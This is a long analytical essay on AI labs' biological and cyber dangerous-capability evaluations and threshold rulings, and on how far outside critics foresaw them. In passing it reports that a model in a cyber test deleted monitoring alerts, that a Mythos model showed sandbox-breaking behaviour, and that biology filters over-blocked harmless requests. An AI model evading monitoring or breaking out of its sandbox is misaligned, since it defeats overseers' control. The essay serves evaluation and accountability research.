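Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's questions in their own declared specialities, with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. The human score is so low partly because of the marking. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) explains that the virologists had to select every correct statement on a list, which is harder than choosing a single best answer. When OpenAI ran the questions in the easier format, the average human score was 40%.

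The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% on the test, so a model had passed the average virologist three months before o1-preview came out. GPT-4o also passed the human average in OpenAI's format. If beating virologists on this test meant crossing the biological threshold, models that no prominent critic was calling High would have crossed it in mid-2024. The test does show that a rare kind of knowledge has become easy to get. But experts wrote the questions, and they already knew which details of each failed experiment were relevant. A novice has to notice and describe those details before a model can help, and then carry out the fix.

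Outsiders drew conclusions of varying strength from the results. Donoughe was "a little nervous" and thought it sensible to be careful about who gets these abilities. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. He and Laura Hiscott went a little further in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 22 April 2025), writing that the dangerous capabilities people had long warned about "may be arriving now." Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the boldest claim, telling Chow that many more people with much less training would be able to handle and manipulate viruses.

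OpenAI had ruled on o3 the week before. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the first under its rewritten framework, the company put the model below High in every area. Its biological results were mixed:

- On long questions about making a biological threat, the version of o3 without refusals scored above 20% at all five stages, and OpenAI noted that the test was close to its ceiling.
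- On SecureBio's virology questions, all the models beat the average human.
- On the rewritten ProtocolQA, o3 stayed below the experts' consensus score of 54%. One version, which could browse the web, reached 43% and so just beat the median scientist.
- On the Gryphon questions, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert and fell short of the consensus.

OpenAI did not say which of these results kept o3 below High, or what score would have moved it to High. It also dropped the summary's sentence about hands-on laboratory skills, on which the o1-preview ruling had depended. Instead, it repeated a warning first given in February in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

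Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, objected to that gap between results and ruling in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (9 June 2025). He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all reported strong results on dangerous tasks but mostly failed to explain why those results meant the models were safe. He also thought the companies were getting less out of their models than a determined user could, and publishing too little for anyone to tell how much less. His example for biology was OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement. In a comment under his own post, however, he wrote that such tests might not really matter. Righetti continued to work on the same problem, and in October 2025 *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared companies' reports with STREAM, a standard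 for reporting such tests.

Stein-Perlman's challenge held up for o3. Thirty-eight days after his post, OpenAI placed a model with very similar test scores on the other side of the threshold from o3, so no one could have worked out where the threshold was from the scores alone.

The inferences from the virology test were less accurate or have yet to be tested properly. Hendrycks and Hiscott's "may be arriving now" held up as a prediction about rulings, since Anthropic made its ruling 30 days later and OpenAI 86 days later. But both rulings were precautionary, and OpenAI had said much the same about its own models two months before the op-ed, so the prediction deserves only modest credit. Inglesby's claim, about what people with little training would be able to do, is the only one here that a laboratory trial can test directly. The novice trial did not support it for mid-2025 models, but he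 gave no date, so it could still prove true of later models.

### Anthropic and OpenAI switch on their safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its first model with ASL-3 protections. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not yet determined whether the model required them. Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but it began preparing the protections in advance because it thought upcoming models were at increasing risk of meeting the threshold (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but said it had ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

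Anthropic presented this as voluntary caution, which its policy allows, but the stronger protections appear to have been compulsory. The policy required them for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic had written in the model's system card that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under Anthropic's rule, Righetti's "I can't tell" about o1-preview would have been enough to require stronger safeguards, if the company agreed with him.

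Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was less guarded in public. He told TIME that someone might try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025). This comes close to claiming that the model had crossed the threshold, but Kaplan said only "might", and Anthropic's written ruling is the better guide to what the company was prepared to defend.

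Epoch AI's staff reviewed biological testing by eight developers and found the evidence for the ruling thin. Anthropic was the most thorough, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3, but Anthropic's most relevant experiment was hard to interpret. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model, and Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant extra risk. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the marking scheme.

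Epoch AI argues, as Righetti does, that a bad score on these tests is reassuring but a good score leaves the risk largely unclear. By mid-2025 models were doing well on nearly all the tests. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the evidence did not show that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in acting.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it was treating the model, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it reasoned that earlier models were already on the cusp of High and each new one was a little better, so a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if none looked important alone.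 The month before, OpenAI's head of safety systems had said he expected some successors of o3 to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

The agent and o3 scored similarly on OpenAI's own written tests. The agent did no better than o3 on the virology questions, and its score on the rewritten ProtocolQA was the highest so far but still below the median scientist's. After OpenAI removed more leaked answers, o3's score, which had just beaten the median scientist's, also fell below it. On the Gryphon questions, the agent, like o3, scored between the individual experts and their consensus.

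Most of the new evidence came from outside testers. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested a version of the agent without refusals and found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources, where it was better. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which would make almost any other model look better by comparison. Still, the agent's advantage on these tasks fits Righetti's 2024 warning that o1-preview might do better with powerful tools for searching the scientific literature.

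OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with the agent. They thought it would greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back months and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a persistent novice with resources. In September 2024, OpenAI had cited missing hands-on skills as the reason for ruling o1-preview below High. In July 2025, its experts reported that novices still lacked those skills, but OpenAI ruled the agent High anyway. The models had improved by then, but the company had also become less willing to treat the lack of those skills as decisive.

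The public evidence can't settle whether o3 had already crossed the High threshold. OpenAI's cumulative argument implies that o3 was only just below it, and SecureBio's comparison supports this. The novice trial, which tested models of about the same age, suggests that neither o3 nor the agent was giving novices much practical help. None of the critics discussed here flatly claimed that o3 had crossed, so OpenAI's below-High ruling does not refute any of them.

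### Was the danger exaggerated?

Sceptics of biological risk from language models argued that the real obstacles to making a weapon are physical. Epoch AI set out their two main objections. The first is that making a weapon takes manual skill, which people acquire only by doing experiments and which no written test measures. The second is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without somebody noticing.

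Epoch AI accepted that developers' tests had not resolved these objections, but doubted that the objections were decisive. Virologists who discuss the danger do not treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Much unwritten knowledge is not manual, and models had demonstrated some of it. Many people also already have access to a laboratory.

The sceptics' argument about manual skill has held up so far, at least for models of mid-2025. The novice trial was the kind of experiment that Epoch AI said was needed, and its result supported the sceptics. The trial did not test the objection about infrastructure, because the novices worked in a laboratory from the start. It also does not show that the precautions were a mistake, because neither company had a result like this in May and July 2025.

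Failed predictions would be the best evidence that outsiders were prone to false alarms, but most of these critics made claims that were almost impossible to prove wrong. Righetti and Stein-Perlman criticised evidence, while Donoughe, Hendrycks and Inglesby named neither a threshold nor a date. *AI and Biological Risk*, the independent forecaster's post described earlier, came closest to a proper forecast, giving late 2025 as the date for models that could help novices. The novice trial suggests that date was too early, but it tested models a few months older than the ones the forecast was about and could not rule out a modest effect.

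## Has later evidence supported the biological rulings?

Anthropic and OpenAI made their 2025 biological rulings as precautions. Later evidence could show that the companies were too cautious, or that models they had ruled below the threshold should have been placed above it. The tests available in mid-2025 were a poor basis for either conclusion.

### What the tests behind ASL-3 left out

Anson Ho and Arden Berg reviewed developers' biological tests for Epoch AI in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic switched on ASL-3. They counted how much of the evidence came from benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. The share was about 40% at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind, and three public sets turned up most often:

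- The Virology Capabilities Test, which Epoch AI thought much the most informative of the three.
- LAB-Bench, a broad set of biology research questions that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, so real ones may look different, and an attacker could simply look up the correct procedure.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, which struck Ho and Berg as closer to a science quiz than to real work.

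By then models had almost no room left to improve on the last two. Anthropic described the virology test as saturated too, but Epoch AI thinks this was probably a mistake, since even the best model still got most of the questions wrong. A model can beat the average expert on a test and still have room to improve, so the test can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

Participants in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Meta's earlier trial for Llama 3 worked only with text. Very few studies had observed novices using a model in a laboratory, and those were small or short, usually with ten participants or fewer.

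Outside testers had not filled the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute compared five models in May 2024 but did not name them, and four of the eight developers Epoch AI reviewed (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they ran biological tests. Developers also rarely ran their private tests on each other's models. Epoch AI gives the example of o4-mini, which was broadly as capable as Opus 4 but never went through Anthropic's planning trial. OpenAI put o4-mini below High in April, and Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May, so models of similar general ability ended up on opposite sides of very similar thresholds. Both decisions were defensible under the companies' different policies, but treating them as measurements of the models would be misleading.

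Some sceptics think the public evidence was still thin in 2026. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger cremieux accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little evidence of biological competence, and fears that this will lead to regulation that holds back medicine. The complaint about evidence is fair, but it doesn't count against taking a precaution, because weak evidence of danger doesn't show that the models are safe. Ho and Berg warned that even laboratory trials could overstate the models' help, for example by supplying a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it by running for too short a time.

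### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial whose result the forecasters had got so wrong. Luca Righetti, a senior author, had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview in 2024 and had since moved to METR. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

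Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group with AI models or a group with only the internet. From 26 June 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

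| Measure | Internet only | Internet plus AI models | Ratio, AI to internet (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Core tasks, statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, statistical model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

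So few people finished that the researchers ran another analysis after seeing the data. It pooled all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's skill, and produced the estimate of about 1.4 times. The interval around that estimate runs from success being a quarter less likely with the models to more than two and a half times as likely. According to this analysis, there is about an 85% chance that the models help with a typical task at all.

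Other results point to a small benefit. People with AI models grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, so although the AI group requested materials sooner, it didn't get the right ones more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think less of the models, while the other group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

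The trial's main outcome can't show whether the 2025 rulings were right, because the trial was too small for success rates this low. The researchers had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the lower rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled novices' odds of success, and about a 73% chance if the models tripled them.

Hong and colleagues' estimate of a 1.4-fold increase in success is hard to judge against the thresholds because the thresholds don't define "significant". The upper end of the estimate's interval is about half the fivefold improvement that Anthropic looked for in its planning trial. That is reassuring if one accepts the comparison, though Anthropic's figure concerns written plans and Hong and colleagues' concerns laboratory tasks. Someone who thinks that making success 40% more likely across thousands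 of would-be attackers is already too much would see the same estimate as a warning.

Participants in the trial could also switch freely between models on both sides of the threshold, including o3, which OpenAI had ruled below High, and Opus 4, which was under ASL-3. GPT-5 became available only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and ChatGPT Agent, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, was not among the models listed. So the results can't show whether the developers placed the right models above the threshold.

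The study had both of the biases that Epoch AI had warned about. The novices got a working laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project, which makes real attempts look easier than they are. But they also had only four hours of training with AI models and no reason to persist for months, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate.

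On balance, the trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 was over Anthropic's threshold, and it mildly supports OpenAI's decision to leave o3 below High. But Anthropic could not have used it to rule out significant help for novices, because the interval includes a doubling of success.

Anthropic has since used stronger language, though about newer models. In October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) quotes the filing as stating that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully assist people developing such weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and companies have legal reasons to describe risks broadly in such filings. The statement isn't specific to novices, so it adds little to the question about 2025.

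### What METR was allowed to check

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was a harder case than o3 because the company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and OpenAI can't take them back. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained the model further, as an attacker might, to remove its refusals and strengthen its biology and hacking skills. It then tested whether the result reached the High threshold and concluded that it did not.

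OpenAI asked several outside groups to review this work, including METR, which published an account in October 2025. OpenAI wanted suggestions for better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities or for additional tests, limited to those it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI asked it whether the reasons behind the High threshold were clear, but not whether they were sound. The reviewers started from a draft paper and test transcripts for a different model, o4-mini.

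METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several were about ProtocolQA, because a model's score on it looked likely to decide whether OpenAI called the model High. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, fixed it and reran all the models. It also added biology procedures with deliberate errors to the model's extra training, so that the model would practise something close to the test.

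OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's tally adds up to eight, and the ninth is presumably the one it classed as only partly addressed, a request for clear criteria for calling a model High, including which experts it would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it uses "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". The mention of safeguards is odd, because a capability threshold is supposed to describe what a model can do without them. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them.

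METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to show OpenAI its account before publication. It says its conclusions stayed the same but it made one material edit, after OpenAI asked it to remove a passage about differences between the draft and the published paper on those same criteria.

METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than it would have alone. It is much weaker evidence that the model was below the High threshold, because the reviewers could improve the tests but could not see what score would have changed the ruling. Stein-Perlman had asked OpenAI to explain this in June 2025, and the reviewers could not get an explanation either, despite having far better access.

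### Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's rating?

A July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, if correct, makes OpenAI's biological rulings look less firm than its system cards suggest. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal reported that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company reportedly lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, although employees kept finding troubling answers after the release.

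OpenAI's published rulings show no such change. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High from its release, as a precaution. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, published on 12 November 2025, it wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry. If OpenAI had officially moved GPT-5 below High that autumn, it would have been treating GPT-5.1 more strictly than GPT-5, which is possible but strange.

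Both accounts could still be true. OpenAI may keep an internal rating that is separate from its rulings under the Preparedness Framework. Or staff may have rated the risk that remained after safeguards, which can fall while the model's abilities stay the same. Both explanations are guesses. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's reply to the Journal, in which the company said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. Pearl's summary includes nothing about the rating, so it does not help to choose between the explanations. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the reported downgrade.

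The Journal's other findings are more useful for judging the safeguards than the ruling. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, mostly poisons, and experts who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users. The written tests had already measured roughly this kind of accuracy, so the exchanges add little evidence about what novices can do in a laboratory.

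### Could any model cross CB-2?

By 2026 Anthropic had settled the question about novices for its strongest models, ruling that they had reached CB-1, the threshold for known chemical or biological weapons. The argument moved to CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and ruled that model below CB-2. It made the same ruling for Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

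Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold during this run. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the rules Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview, describes CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The new wording instead requires that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company reported that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold.

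Under the old wording, a model that gives the relevant actors significant uplift sounds very much like one that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic might still have defended the same ruling, because it wrote only that its models "may" give such uplift, and the old definition also required a weapon of extraordinary destructiveness. But an outsider who had predicted a CB-2 crossing under the old wording could reasonably claim at least partial credit, and the new wording makes that claim very hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worried that the new version covers nothing else.

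A more basic criticism appeared on the forum LessWrong under the title *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*. The critic argues that no company can ethically test whether its model can take someone all the way to a working novel weapon, so every available test measures only part of the process, such as knowledge or planning. A company needs evidence about something close to the whole process to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but one missing or uncertain part is enough to show that it has not. The evidence will therefore tend to favour "not crossed", even if everyone at the company is honest. The critic's example is Mythos 5, which Anthropic ruled below CB-2 while still adding protective measures. No threshold had triggered these measures, so they were at the company's discretion.

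The critic proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how much faster people complete a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The company would commit in advance to which results trigger more protection. Partial evidence would then count towards escalation, and the company would have to justify not escalating. The critic admits to lacking the expertise to define the levels, and this is a large gap because choosing the numbers is the hard part. OpenAI had intermediate levels until 2025 and still decided what counted as Medium.

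The Mythos 5.2 results show what such a level might look like. Anthropic had expert teams work with the model for 16 hours on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz quotes the company's findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the task in the time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how novel a small variation was.

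If Anthropic had committed beforehand to escalate at, say, ten working days saved, Mythos 5.2 would have triggered escalation and Opus 5.5 would not. Under CB-2 as it stands, the ruling stayed the same even though the time saved nearly doubled, which supports the critic's point about asymmetry. But a trigger based on time has a weakness, since saving someone three weeks on a plan that would not work is not obviously dangerous. Mowshowitz agreed with the ruling but wanted to know what number would have changed it, and he doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a real crossing in advance.

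Other outsiders reached a similar view of the previous model. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but faulted the evidence on three counts. The ruling depended heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. On an automated test of RNA sequence design, the model got a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants got two to three hours, worth several hundred dollars in skilled labour. The model might have scored better with a larger budget. Anthropic had also let third parties examine a near-final version for other risks, including autonomy, but had disclosed no outside check on chemical and biological risks.

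The last objection is the strongest because the remedy clearly exists. SecureBio does biosecurity assessments of models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside groups tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but it mentions them in connection with unsafe behaviour, not biology.

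Meanwhile, Anthropic has been relaxing some of its biological safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by about 85%. It still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless work, so the change doesn't mean it now thinks its CB-1 ruling was wrong.

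In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Trained scientists are closer to the people CB-2 is about than the undergraduates in the Hong trial were. No public trial has yet measured how much a 2026 model helps trained scientists in a laboratory.

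## Did outsiders foresee the rise in cyber capability?

OpenAI made its first High ruling in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, nearly seven months after its first in biology. Like the biological rulings, it was a precaution. But outsiders can check cyber ability much more directly than biological ability, because a tester can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

### What OpenAI showed about GPT-5.3-Codex

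The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes and runs software for long stretches without supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) admits to having no "definitive evidence" that the model reaches the threshold. OpenAI ruled it High because it was the first model to pass all three of the company's cyber tests, so the company could no longer rule out a crossing:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.
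- CVE-Bench asks the model to attack web applications that have known vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can use), without describing those vulnerabilities. OpenAI scores the share of single attempts that succeed, because it wants to measure consistency.
- Cyber Range is a set of 15 multi-step attacks on simulated networks. One success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, also ran its own challenges on a near-final version.

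| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (ruled below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (ruled High) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 52% | 53% |

The two models did equally well on capture-the-flag, so the change of ruling came from the other two tests. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High. But on CVE-Bench, the model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three successes out of 102.

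The improvement on Cyber Range was larger. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and broke in. Earlier models had needed hints. But one success in 16 attempts is a lenient standard, and OpenAI acknowledges that the range does not represent a hardened target. In the scenario with the most active defences, the model first succeeded by finding a key left in a log by mistake, using it to enter the monitoring system and deleting the alerts. It failed the scenario after OpenAI fixed the mistake.

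Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to the GPT-5.2 models. The model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, because it lost track of what it was doing between stages and did not adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong. Irregular called the High label conservative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the model on a simulated company network with no defenders, and it did not complete that attack either.

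GPT-5.3-Codex therefore probably could not automate whole operations against hardened targets. It is less clear whether it reached High by the other route, automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, but Irregular's vulnerability tests give no reason to think it did when the GPT-5.2 models had not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a stronger claim than the system card, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. OpenAI delayed full access for developers and limited the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals, though critics soon disputed whether it had applied all the safeguards its framework requires.

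### Why capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled

GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The November result came three months before the ruling.

Much of the rise probably came from the model's ability to work on longer tasks, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) names as a primary cause of the improvement. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools produce a lot of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can condense its earlier work and continue, and OpenAI let it fill its context window up to ten times.

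Irregular found no improvement when it tested the same model without making full use of this feature. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium and one hard. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Both companies' results can be right, because the model had become much better at long searches and Irregular's set-up did little to bring that out. Readers who relied on Irregular's numbers would have underestimated progress over the next few months, though OpenAI's might have led them to think the model had already crossed the threshold.

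On 18 November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for cybersecurity because the model still made too many mistakes to carry out large-scale attacks. OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, it also rated the next model in the series below High, but called it "very capable" in cybersecurity.

### What outsiders had said before the ruling

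Outside researchers were cautious at first. In February 2024, *Hacking with AI*, from the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab, said there was "not yet evidence" that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help. AISI's tests support that assessment for the models of the time. The best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no tested model completed an expert-level one before April 2025.

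By the end of 2025, the evidence of AI hacking ability had changed more than the conclusions drawn from it. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (16 December 2025) reported that a Stanford system called Artemis had searched for bugs in one of the university's networks and beaten nine of the ten human researchers who took part. Irregular told Axios of "growing evidence" that models were improving at offensive tasks, only 18 months after they had struggled with basic logic. Axios still judged that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach".

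OpenAI made its High ruling 51 days later. This doesn't refute Axios' judgment, since OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out such attacks, and Irregular's tests suggested that it couldn't. Irregular was also right about the trend, but it named no threshold or date, so its observation counts for little as a forecast. The closest thing to a dated prediction is still the lone Metaculus forecast, whose date was more than two months too late. The AI 2025 respondents had also underestimated Cybench scores.

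Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, can claim a kind of early warning. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, his *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* pointed readers back to a warning he had given Politico in January 2025. Politico had asked him for a "black swan", an unlikely event with very large consequences. Naming such an event doesn't mean predicting that it will probably happen, so his answer can't be scored against a ruling.

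### How fast AISI thought cyber ability was growing

AISI, which tests models for the UK government, had the best outside measurements. It had studied more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tracks progress by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

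AISI gives every task in a set an expert completion time, records which tasks each model solves, and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, called its time horizon. It then fits a curve to the best models' horizons over time to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

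A 16-minute time horizon would grow to about 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Two models released in the spring of 2026 then went well past both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the set, which take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. Because the models solved nearly every task in the set, AISI could not estimate their time horizons precisely. It also did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

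The measure has weaknesses that could make models look either less or more capable than they are. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per task so that it can compare models over time, and this understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. The tasks are also self-contained, so they omit much of what a real attack involves.

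Both of AISI's estimates were too slow if read as forecasts. AISI did not offer them as such, and it said its evidence could not show when models would reach a particular capability threshold.

### The 32-step network test

AISI also built simulated networks for models to attack from beginning to end. One, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, represents a network with industrial equipment. The model starts with access to the network and gets up to 100 million tokens.

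| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in AISI's later report | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the network. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

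The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least that large would occur more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is somewhat better evidence, since no other model had finished it.

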